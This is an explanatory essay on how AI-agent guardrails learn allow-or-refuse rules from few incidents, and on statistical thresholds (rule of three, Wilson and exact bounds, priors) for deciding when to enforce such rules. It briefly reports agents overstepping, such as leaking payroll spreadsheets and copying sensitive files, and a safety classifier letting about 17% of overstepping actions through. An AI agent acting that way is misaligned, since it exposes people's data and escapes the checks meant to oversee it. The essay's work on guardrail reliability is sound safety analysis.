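# Learned guardrail rules for AI agents when observations are few

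## Learned guardrails and the period when they have little to learn from

An AI agent is a program in which a generative model not only writes text but also takes actions, such as sending email, editing files, running commands and changing records. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". This discretion makes agents useful but also hard to control. The user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, so nobody has approved those steps beforehand.

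A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that allows an action, refuses it or warns about it. It usually applies when the agent calls a tool. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that receives the agent's plan and proposed call before anything runs. It passes the call, blocks it, or returns a correction, such as a missing parameter, so that the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the block becomes permanent and a person gets an alert.

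Such checks are in everyday use. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode where a classifier reviews tool calls instead of the user. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

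Most guardrails apply rules that somebody wrote before deployment. Some also derive rules from incidents, corrections and logged runs. Each of these learned rules consists of a condition and a decision (allow or refuse). Early on there are few cases, and a rule that has been right three times out of three may still be a bad rule.

### Why some guardrails learn

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on local facts. Anthropic gives the example of a developer's agent pushing code, which is routine if the repository is the team's private one and a leak if it is public. A vendor cannot know which repositories belong to which team. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with a fixed set of instructions and three slots where users can specify what to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to make. Until users fill in the first slot, the classifier treats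 only the repository they are working in as trusted.

Filling in slots by hand soon becomes impractical. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips. A policy listing the agent's permitted inputs would have to name every destination and landmark a traveller might ask about. Patterns shorten the list, since one pattern can cover every email address at the organisation's own domain, but somebody still has to know which pattern is right.

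A deeper difficulty is that the plan is often still incomplete when a user hands authority to an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) puts this problem first in its survey and describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant may process the records with an outside service, which discloses them to another company, or pass the draft to a second agent for review. Delivering the report then sends the information outside the organisation. Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it, and a change of contact can invalidate a message that is already waiting to go out. Anyone writing all the rules in advance would have to foresee each of these possibilities.

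People often write rules for an agent after it makes an error. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers reported changing their agent's rules to correct an error, most often by adding a prohibition. People also write rules that grant permission. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule by hand, and many of these rules were broad enough in practice to let any command through. A learned guardrail automates writing rules after an error, and it has the same weakness, because the person or program writing the rule is usually responding to a single failure.

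### The life of a learned rule

A learned rule starts from cases labelled by whether the action should have gone ahead. The labels may come from a user's complaint, an employee who refused an action when asked, an automatic incident detector, or a log of runs presumed harmless.

The next step is to turn the cases into a candidate rule, which does not yet affect any decision. A language model now usually does this. The system in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), for example, looks for incidents after each step of an agent's work. If it finds that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, the agent deletes the copy and then drafts a rule: whenever it is about to run Python code, check whether the plan involves copying files from system directories into user folders, and if so, block it.

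The next step is checking the rule, which is where systems differ most. A check may test whether the rule is well formed, conflicts with an existing rule, would overturn earlier correct decisions, or has enough cases to support it. AIR needs only one incident to add a rule, which can block plans from the next task on. Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 95% at preventing recurrence across three types of agent. That is a good result for incident response, but a rule that blocked every use of the tool involved would score equally well on this measure.

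AgentGuardian, the system of Abaev and colleagues, first collects logs during a staging period in which people use the agent normally. From those logs it derives the inputs and tool-call sequences that it will later permit. Rare inputs can be dropped, either through a minimum-frequency threshold or after review by IT staff.

Once a rule passes its checks, the guardrail enforces it. As cases accumulate, the operator can narrow, widen or withdraw the rule, but people tend to skip withdrawal. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept a ledger of one repository that three coding agents edited daily for six weeks. Over 41 days the total rule text roughly tripled, from 4,921 words to 15,122, despite one round of manual pruning. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later replayed five old failures on a current model, with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur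 either way. Three runs per condition provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a rule can keep blocking actions after it is no longer needed.

Learned rules come in three forms:

- Text placed in a prompt. A language model acting as the guardrail reads the rule beside the proposed action and decides; Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, store their rules this way.
- An executable condition. Code tests fields of the action, such as the recipient's organisation, and gives the same answer every time for the same fields, as in the rules of Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*.
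- An instruction to the agent. The rule joins the agent's own context and nothing intercepts the action, which is how the 15 rules that Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, distilled from 461 failures work.

Strictly, an instruction to the agent is not a guardrail, because the agent can ignore it. A rule written as an executable condition is also easier to test than one written as text. A developer can run the condition over a year of old logs in moments and count exactly how many actions it would have blocked. For a text rule, the count depends on how a model interprets the rule each time.

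### Keeping a rule's score

A rule's scope is the set of actions it applies to. Its support, *s*, is the number of labelled cases in that scope whose labels match the rule's decision, and its contradiction, *c*, is the number whose labels don't match. The rule's observed accuracy is *s* / (*s* + *c*).

True accuracy, written θ, is the share of future cases within the rule's scope that the rule would decide correctly. Whether enforcing the rule was a good idea depends on θ, but we can compute only the observed accuracy. When observations are few, the observed accuracy can differ greatly from θ.

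A false refusal blocks a legitimate action, and a false allow lets a harmful one through. A rule that refuses can err only by false refusal, so its 1 − θ is the share of actions in its scope that it wrongly blocks. A rule that allows can err only by false allow. A whole guardrail can make both errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a script that searched commands for forbidden strings, and it blocked a harmless edit that merely quoted one of them. It would also have missed a destructive reset command with another option before the word "reset", because the rule's scope did not cover commands written that way.

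In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (about 40) and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped (about nine). There were only 52 cases because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. Anthropic's own staff used the agent every day, so a single department should expect far fewer. In a typical miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier and the classifier treated that as standing consent. Anthropic wrote that "One approval isn't a pattern", and three incidents may also be too few to establish one.

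### Two cold starts

A cold start is the period when a system, or a single rule in it, has too few observations for anyone to judge it reliably. The term covers two situations that need different remedies.

A new deployment has no local data, so the base guardrail, the fixed guardrail for cases that no learned rule covers, handles every case. An operator can live with its defaults for a while or run a staging period like AgentGuardian's. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging and that users' valid inputs show the expected range of legitimate work. The second assumption seems harder to check, since a one-month staging period in spring contains no year-end accounts.

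Even in a mature deployment, a new rule has its own cold start, because the log may hold a hundred thousand actions but only a handful of labelled ones within the rule's scope. Of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, only four concerned secrets or privacy, and six were destructive or risky actions.

A deployment's cold start ends as observations accumulate, but every new candidate rule has a cold start of its own. So does every rewritten rule, because changing a rule's condition changes which actions it covers, and the old counts no longer describe it. In a mature deployment, the operator can score a new rule against old labelled cases, though this helps only with kinds of action that have already occurred.

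### Three spreadsheets

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its accounts department's mailbox. The agent answers suppliers, chases unpaid invoices and sends files to people who ask for them. The base guardrail blocks passwords and malware but has no rule about spreadsheets.

In the first six weeks, staff file three reports. The agent sent a payroll file to a former employee's private address. It sent a list of customers' unpaid balances to one of those customers. It sent the draft budget to a supplier who had only asked when a payment would arrive. Someone labels all three "should have refused". A language model reads them and proposes a candidate rule: refuse to send a spreadsheet to an outside address. Its support is 3, its contradiction is 0 and its observed accuracy is 100%.

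The proposal is sensible. It fits every incident, and a careful office manager might have written it. But the outside auditors, who come once a year, have not yet asked for anything. For some weeks, much of what they want is a spreadsheet sent to an outside address. Suppose the agent receives 200 requests for such spreadsheets over a full year, and 150 are legitimate requests from the auditors, the bank and the tax adviser. Then θ is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the rule would be wrong 75% of the time, even though it has not been wrong so far.

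If a second company's auditors and bank collected their files only from a secure portal rather than by email, the same rule might be right nearly every time there. Both companies would have the same three reports, so the rule's record could not show that it works at one company and halts the audit at the other. Learning from ordinary traffic instead of incidents would not solve this problem. A staging log from those six weeks contains no mail to the auditors, so a system that permits only actions in its log would block that mail too.

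Waiting also risks more leaks. The company already knows that its agent leaks spreadsheets, and each further leak is a false allow that the candidate rule would have stopped. The company could run the rule in observe-only mode, which logs what the rule would have blocked but lets everything through. This would collect more cases, but the payroll file might go out again in the meantime.

The company needs an acceptance threshold, a standard that a candidate rule's record must meet before the guardrail enforces the rule, so that the choice between these courses doesn't depend on how people feel after the latest incident.

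## What a short record shows about a rule

To set such a standard, the company needs to know how often a bad rule ends up with a good record. The usual calculation treats each labelled case as an independent random draw from the actions in the rule's scope. The rule decides each case correctly with probability θ, its true accuracy. The number of correct decisions in *n* cases follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly *s* correct decisions is C(*n*, *s*) × θ^*s* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *s*), where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose which *s* of the *n* decisions are correct. For a perfect record, *s* equals *n* and the probability is θ^*n*.

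If a rule that blocks actions has θ = 0.7, three in ten of the actions it blocks are legitimate, and few offices would want to keep it. The probability that it gets its first three cases all right is still 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, so about 34 in a hundred such rules would look flawless at that point. The probability of a perfect record falls to 0.17 after five cases and 0.03 after ten.

An excellent rule, with θ = 0.98, gets three out of three cases right with probability 0.94. So a perfect score on three cases is only 2.7 times as likely from the excellent rule as from the poor one. A perfect score on ten cases is 29 times as likely.

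The spreadsheet rule in the accounts department was much worse than either, with θ = 0.25. If someone had picked three of the year's 200 requests at random, the chance that all three were leaks would have been about 1.5%. The rule still got a perfect record because staff report leaks but don't report spreadsheets that reach the auditors as they should. The binomial calculations assume the favourable case, in which the labelled cases resemble the future ones. If the cases are selected in this way, or linked to one another, a short record is weaker evidence than the calculations suggest.

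### The rule of three

The same reasoning also works backwards, from a clean record to the error rates that could plausibly have produced it. Doctors have a well-known shortcut for this, published by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). If none of *n* patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*.

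Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gives the derivation. If the risk is *e*, the probability of no event in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls as *e* rises. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives the upper bound:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher risk would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 3 in the shortcut comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *e*, the logarithm of 1 − *e* is close to −*e*, so *n* × *e* is about 3.

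For a learned rule, *e* is the error rate, 1 − θ. A rule that has been right three times out of three could have an error rate as high as 63%. The bound falls to 26% after ten cases without an error and to just under 5% after 59. The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for short records. It gives 100% for three cases, and Eypasch recommends it only above 30, though it is already close at 20 (15% against an exact 14%). Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found by trial that 3/(*n* + 1.7) overstates the exact bound by 1.1% at three cases and understates it by less than 1% for more than three.

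Eypasch wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. None of the published series in the article included a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds nevertheless ranged from 4 to 120 such injuries per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique based on one such study.

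The phrase "95% confident" describes how reliable the method is. If someone repeatedly calculated such bounds on fresh samples, the bounds would be correct at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that a particular rule with three clean cases has a 95% chance of an error rate below 63%. The chance that a particular rule is good also depends on how many of the candidate rules were good.

### Lower bounds for any record

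The rule of three applies only to records with no errors. A guardrail rule with 18 correct decisions and two wrong ones needs a more general formula, and statisticians have several. In the formulas below, *n* = *s* + *c* is the number of labelled cases, θ̂ = *s*/*n* is the observed accuracy, and *z* is a constant from the normal distribution.

- Wald: θ̂ − *z* × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/*n*)
- Wilson: [θ̂ + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z* × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
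- Beta posterior: the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, which describes what to believe about θ after the record if every value of θ seemed equally likely before it
- Hoeffding: θ̂ − √(ln(1/0.05)/(2*n*))
- Exact, or Clopper–Pearson: the 5th percentile of a Beta(*s*, *c* + 1) distribution, which for a clean record equals 0.05^(1/*n*)

An operator deciding whether to enforce a rule worries only that the rule is worse than it looks, so a one-sided lower bound fits the question better than a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of error between the top and the bottom, so its lower end is a 97.5% bound and lies below the one-sided 95% bound. The constant *z* is 1.96 for the two-sided interval and 1.645 for the one-sided bound. Standard software often returns the two-sided interval, and people quote its lower end without noticing the difference.

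Here are the lower bounds on true accuracy for three perfect records. The last is 59 cases long because that is the shortest perfect record whose exact one-sided bound exceeds 0.95.

| Method (95%) | Sides | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | either | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wilson | two-sided | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Wilson | one-sided | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | one-sided | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
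| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | one-sided | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Hoeffding | one-sided | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Wald row is useless, although most introductory textbooks teach the Wald formula. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is θ(1 − θ), and since θ is unknown, the formula uses the estimate θ̂ in its place. After a perfect record, θ̂ is 1, so the estimated variance is 1 × 0 = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, whether the record has three cases or three thousand.

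Wilson's method avoids this by calculating the variance from each possible θ instead of from the record. For example, a θ of 0.6 implies a variance of 0.24 whatever the record. The interval contains every θ for which the observed accuracy would be unsurprising. For a perfect record, the lower bound is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which is always below 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small AI benchmarks, tested these methods on simulated data. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. With three questions, a simple hand calculation shows that they miss it at least half the time. When true accuracy is spread evenly, the scores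 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and a score of 0 or 3 produces an interval with no width, which misses the true accuracy.

More data doesn't reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, the share of samples for which the interval contains the true value. For an event with a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because, at 592 cases, the interval for a record with exactly one event ends just below 0.5%, and such records are common. The interval for a rule that errs once in 200 decisions would have the same problem.

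For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Beta posterior with a slightly different starting point, and Bowyer and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) use Wilson's interval for agents that operate phone and computer interfaces, where an evaluator may run each task only a few times. They say its coverage is close to the stated level even with three runs.

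But this advice is for two-sided intervals, and it applies less well to the one-sided bound that a guardrail needs. Brown and colleagues warn that the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution causes more error in one-sided intervals. In the three-case column, for example, the one-sided Wilson bound after three correct decisions is 0.53. A rule with a true accuracy of 0.52 gets three out of three 14% of the time, so its bound is too high 14% of the time, not 5%.

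The exact bound's error rate never exceeds its stated level. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't insist on that guarantee. But an operator about to let a rule block other people's work has a fair reason to insist on it, and after ten clean cases the exact bound is only slightly more conservative (0.74 against 0.79). The exact bound also gives the rule of three, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that none of the other popular non-Bayesian methods does.

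The Hoeffding bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial marks, and takes one line of code. However, it always allows for the largest possible variance, even when a rule almost never errs. It therefore needs 600 cases without an error to reach 0.95, while the exact bound needs 59. For right-or-wrong labels, there seems to be little reason to use it instead of the exact bound.

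### How many candidates were good to begin with

All but one of these bounds use only the record. The Beta posterior also needs a prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about θ beforehand. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which people often regard as neutral.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when an event has never been observed. If the event has not occurred in ten trials, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 24% on its probability, while other priors from the same supposedly uninformative family can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would make little difference if the record were long.

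Winkler and colleagues take their main example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. But a radiologist would hardly have expected a risk that high. Winkler and colleagues therefore start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times the old. After the 167 patients, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 0.11%.

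Winkler and colleagues also object that a uniform prior puts half its weight on probabilities above 50%, which is absurd for a drug reaction. This objection is weaker for learned rules, because a rule can easily be wrong most of the time, as the spreadsheet rule was.

The natural prior probability that a learned rule is good is the share of good rules among the candidates that the system proposes. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are good, with a true accuracy of 0.98, and 800 are poor, with a true accuracy of 0.7. After three cases each, about 188 good candidates and 274 poor ones have a perfect record. A candidate with three out of three is therefore good with probability 188/(188 + 274) = 0.41, so it is still more likely to be poor.

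After ten cases, about 163 good candidates and 23 poor ones have perfect records, and the probability rises to 0.88. It depends heavily on the starting share:

| Share of good candidates | Good, given 3 of 3 | Good, given 5 of 5 | Good, given 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

A rule from a source that is usually wrong deserves less trust after ten clean cases than a rule from a source that is right half the time does after three. So a change in how the system drafts its rules, such as a weaker model or a vaguer prompt, can change how much trust the same record justifies.

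A wrong decision is also much stronger evidence than a correct one. Each correct decision multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 0.98/0.7 = 1.4. Each wrong decision multiplies them by 0.02/0.3, or one fifteenth, which cancels about eight correct ones. A candidate that makes one wrong decision in its first ten cases is probably poor.

Real candidate rules vary in quality by degrees rather than falling into two grades, and the operator doesn't know in advance what share are good. The operator can estimate that share by following up earlier candidates from the same source, including those that never went live, but this takes time, and the first estimates will also rest on few observations. I think even a rough estimate is more helpful than a uniform prior chosen because it seems to assume little.

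A cautious bound is also the wrong number for some purposes. Smith, one of the three authors, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average of the posterior distribution gave 5.3%. The rule of three gave the lower chance because its estimate of the false-positive rate was higher.

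The same holds for a guardrail. In the example where a fifth of the candidates are good, a rule that has decided three out of three cases correctly will decide its next case correctly with probability 0.41 × 0.98 + 0.59 × 0.7 = 0.81. An operator forecasting the number of wrong refusals should use that figure, which implies an error rate of 19%. The exact lower bound of 0.37, which implies an error rate of 63%, indicates how bad the rule could plausibly be.

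### Nine errors that did not come back

Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), both at Microsoft, provide a real record for these calculations in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*. Their coding agents served a platform of more than 35 services. Whenever a reviewer's comment on the agent's code pointed to a mistake that could plausibly recur, an engineer added a rule to a file that every agent loads at the start of a session. Over four weeks the file grew from five behavioural rules to 18. The same statistics apply to these rules, although they are instructions to the agent rather than a guardrail.

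Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine classes of error after adding a rule for each. These included closing a shared network client that the surrounding framework manages and leaving a new client off a security allowlist. The researchers counted 74 exposures, six to ten per class, and no recurrences.

With no recurrences in 74 exposures, the exact upper bound on the average recurrence rate over all nine classes is 4.0%. The bound for a single class is much higher because each class has few exposures. It ranges from 26% for the classes with ten exposures to 39% for the class with six, and would be 31% for a class with eight, which is about the average.

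The two figures are compatible. If eight of the errors never recurred and the ninth still recurred in 31% of sessions, the average would be about 3.4%, well within the pooled bound. Somebody deciding whether to rely on the allowlist rule needs the bound for the class of error it covers, which is 35% after seven clean exposures.

Even eight exposures per class is probably an overestimate, because the count includes every session after a class's rule, whatever happened in it. Only four of the 11 sessions were for generating code. Three were for reviewing other people's changes and two for investigating incidents, and an agent reading logs after an outage may have no reason to register a network client. If only the four code-generation sessions gave an error the chance to recur, the bound for one class would be at least 53%. But a long coding session might offer several chances, which the count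 also ignores. The 74 exposures also come from the same ten later sessions, counted once for each class, so they are not independent.

The missing comparison seems to me the larger problem.

A clean record is strong evidence that a rule works only if the error was common before the rule. Suppose an agent makes a certain logical slip in one session out of 20. Even without a rule, it would have about a 60% chance of completing ten sessions without that slip. Aggarwal and Ghalaty had no control group and do not report how often each error occurred before its rule. They acknowledge this, call the result observational and do not claim statistical significance. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, most of the old failures did not recur with or without the fix, which suggests that this problem arises in practice.

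A count of recurrences also doesn't show whether a rule is too broad. One early rule required the agent to close every disposable resource after use, but a later rule prohibited closing network clients supplied by the framework. The engineers discovered in a code review that the first rule was wrong for those clients, and they narrowed it.

This deployment ran about 11 sessions in four weeks. At that pace, a single class would need roughly five months to collect the 59 clean exposures that bring its bound below 5%. Aggarwal and Ghalaty propose a quicker and more informative test in which agents run with and without the rules on the same stream of tasks.

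## Acceptance thresholds that demand more of rules with few observations

The simplest acceptance threshold enforces a rule if its observed accuracy is at least a fixed percentage, such as 80%. A rule that decided 100 out of 100 cases correctly passes, and so does a rule that decided its only case correctly. A rule with 79 correct decisions out of 100 fails, although its record is much better evidence of a useful rule than a single correct decision. A rule no better than a coin toss has a 50% chance of passing after its first case.

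Websites that rank products by average rating have the same problem. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends ranking by the Wilson lower bound instead. Miller also rejects subtracting negative ratings from positive ones. Under that method, an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings would score 1,000, and an item with 600 positive and 400 negative would score 200. The first item would rank higher even though 55% of its ratings are positive, compared with 60% for the second. If a guardrail scored rules by subtracting contradictions from support, a mediocre rule could pass simply by applying often.

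So the threshold should apply to the lower bound, not to the observed accuracy. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating control policies for robots, lists the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for every possible score out of ten. Eight out of ten, which just meets the 80% threshold, has a lower bound of 0.49. Even ten out of ten has a lower bound of only 0.72, so ten cases are too few to show by this standard that a rule is at least 80% accurate.

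### From a lower bound to a required accuracy

Let λ be the level that the lower bound must reach. An operator could calculate the Wilson bound for each rule and compare it with λ, but there is an easier way. The Wilson lower bound, *L*, lies *z* standard errors below the observed accuracy θ̂, where the standard error is the one that a true accuracy of *L* would produce:

θ̂ − *L* = *z* × √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*)

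For a given number of cases, *L* rises whenever θ̂ rises. The lowest observed accuracy that passes is therefore the one for which *L* is exactly λ. Substituting λ for *L* and moving it to the other side gives the acceptance threshold:

θ̂ ≥ λ + *z* × √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*)

The operator chooses λ and *z*, so the right-hand side depends only on the number of cases. The operator can therefore list the passing score for each number of cases before any rule has a record.

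With λ = 0.8 and *z* = 1.96, the required accuracy is 0.8 + 0.784/√*n*, because √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 and 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.784. Only the lower end of the interval matters here, so *z* = 1.96 corresponds to 97.5% confidence. The last two columns below give the chance that a rule passes if its true accuracy is 0.8 (the limit) or 0.9.

| Cases | Required accuracy | Correct decisions needed | Passes if θ = 0.8 | Passes if θ = 0.9 |
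|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 100% | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 16 | 2.8% | 19% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 24 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 50 | 91.1% | 46 | 1.8% | 43% |
| 100 | 87.8% | 88 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 200 | 85.5% | 172 | 1.8% | 97% |

With fewer than 16 cases, the required accuracy is above 100% and no rule can pass. To find this minimum for any λ, set θ̂ to 1, the best possible record. The condition becomes 1 − λ ≥ *z* × √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*). Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

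*n* ≥ λ*z*²/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.8, the minimum is 4 × 3.84 = 15.4, which rounds up to 16 cases. It grows quickly as λ approaches 1, to 35 cases for λ = 0.9, 73 for 0.95 and 381 for 0.99.

The accounts department got three reports about spreadsheets in six weeks. At that rate, it would need about 32 weeks to collect 16. It could collect them faster by labelling every outside request for a spreadsheet, not only the ones that led to complaints. At 200 requests a year, 16 cases would take about a month. But some of those requests would be legitimate, and each of these would contradict the rule. A rule with one contradiction needs at least 25 cases to pass, and a rule with two needs at least 33.

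### Two meanings of "stricter"

The required accuracy in the table falls from 99.6% to 85.5% as cases accumulate because a short record has to be almost perfect to give the operator the same confidence as a long one. A rule whose true accuracy is exactly 0.8 never has more than about a 3% chance of passing, however long its record is. The chance is lower at some lengths because the number of correct decisions has to be a whole number. At 24 cases, for example, the formula still requires a perfect record, which such a rule has only a 0.5% chance of achieving.

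These thresholds can reject good rules when observations are few. A rule that is right 90% of the time will probably fail at 16 cases and almost certainly pass at 200. The limit is the same for both, but 16 cases are too few to tell the rule apart from one whose accuracy is right at the limit.

An operator can also require more confidence in rules with few cases by using a larger *z* for them. Suppose *z* is 3 until a rule has 100 cases and 1.96 after that. The minimum count rises from 16 to 36. At 50 cases, a rule needs 49 correct decisions instead of 46, and a rule with a true accuracy of 0.8 passes about once in 5,000 tries instead of once in 54.

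The formula already accounts for the small number of cases, so this extra demand needs its own justification. One justification is that rules are checked repeatedly, and each check gives a poor rule another chance to pass by luck, which is why many sequential trials set stricter thresholds for early checks. Another is that the source of a rule may usually propose poor ones, and the prior matters most when there are few observations.

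The limit of about 3% applies to a rule that someone checks once, so the threshold doesn't protect against repeated checking. An operator might assume it does because the required accuracy falls as *n* grows.

### Minimum counts and hand-set schedules

A minimum count is easier to explain to staff than a lower bound, but it can give much weaker protection. Suppose a guardrail enforces any rule that has at least 16 cases and an observed accuracy of at least 80%. The Wilson bound also requires at least 16 cases, but a rule with only 16 must get all of them right to pass. Under the simpler test, 13 correct decisions are enough. A rule with a true accuracy of 0.7 gets at least 13 of 16 right 25% of the time, and all 16 right 0.3% of the time.

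*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) combines a minimum count with a smoothed success rate. The agent moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL and learns rules from earlier migrations. When calculating a rule's success rate, it gives less weight to cases with weaker verification and adds some imaginary successes and failures to the record. With one of each, for example, three successes in three cases become four in five, or 80%. This is a more sensible estimate of how often the rule will be right than 100%, but it is still an average and would meet an 80% threshold. For short records, the minimum count therefore has to provide most of the protection against accepting unreliable rules.

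A team might instead set a schedule by hand, such as a perfect record up to 20 cases, 90% up to 100 cases and 80% after that. This resembles the Wilson table, and staff can remember it. However, a rule's chance of passing jumps when the standard drops. A rule with a true accuracy of 0.8 has a 1.2% chance of meeting the standard at 20 cases, an 18% chance at 21 and about a 50% chance at 101. The schedule also shares a flaw with the plain percentage, because it accepts a rule with one correct decision out of one unless the team adds a minimum count.

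A team that prefers a schedule can avoid these jumps by taking its entries from the formula: 16 out of 16, 46 out of 50, and 88 out of 100. This gives staff a simple list and keeps the risk about the same at each number of observations.

### A Wilson threshold in an agent memory

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and minimum count and uses them in a working system. The system is a memory shared by several agents, not a guardrail. The agents practise in separate environments, such as simulated kitchens and bathrooms, and record what worked. One record might describe filling a kettle at the sink and then heating it on the stove. The system replaces specific objects with general roles and counts the episodes across all agents that support or contradict the procedure.

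A procedure enters the shared memory if its one-sided 95% Wilson bound is at least 0.35, and it leaves if later evidence lowers the bound below that level. Each episode counts at most once toward a record, so repeating an action ten times in one episode doesn't add ten pieces of evidence.

With λ = 0.35 and *z* = 1.645, the minimum count is 0.35 × 2.71/0.65 = 1.46, so two clean episodes are enough. The spreadsheet rule, with three out of three and a one-sided bound of 0.53, would pass easily. This low standard makes more sense for a memory than for a guardrail rule. MemCo checks each entry against the agent's current situation before using it, and a poor suggestion may waste only a few steps, whereas a poor guardrail rule blocks the auditors.

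Liao and colleagues also tried the plain share of supporting episodes, with the same cut-off of 0.35. This admitted 736 entries, compared with 426 under the Wilson bound. They tested both memories on simulated household tasks with a Qwen3-32B model. Agents with the smaller memory completed 97.4% of tasks in familiar layouts and 97.9% in new ones, while agents with the larger memory completed 95.1% and 96.4%.

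These differences are small. Four agents each attempted 77 tasks in familiar layouts and 70 in new ones, so the Wilson bound gained seven successes in 308 attempts and four in 280, all from one fixed set of recorded experience. Another result makes the gain look even less certain. When Liao and colleagues lowered λ to 0.25, at which a single clean episode is enough, the Wilson bound admitted 735 entries, compared with 736 for the plain share. Agents with the 735-entry memory completed 96.4% of familiar tasks and 97.9% of new ones. If the two memories were nearly identical, the difference between their results was mostly chance, and it was about as large as the gain attributed to the Wilson bound. The experiment gives good evidence that the bound can remove about 40% of the entries without harm, and weaker evidence that removing them helps.

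Liao and colleagues note that the formula for the required accuracy is algebra and holds for any counts, but the 95% confidence depends on the episodes being independent and having the same chance of success. Giving each episode one vote doesn't make the episodes independent. Even if they were independent, the confidence of Wilson's bound would be only approximately 95%.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on λ. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, by Liu and Kott, compares one-sided 95% lower bounds for samples of 30. Wilson's bound was too high too often when the true proportion was small, and somewhat over-cautious when it was large, though less so than the exact bound. The approximation is poor for MemCo's λ of 0.35 with two episodes, because a procedure that works 35% of the time passes on two clean episodes 12% of the time, not 5%. At λ = 0.8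 the approximation is much closer, and 16 clean cases carry a risk of 2.8% compared with the stated 2.5%.

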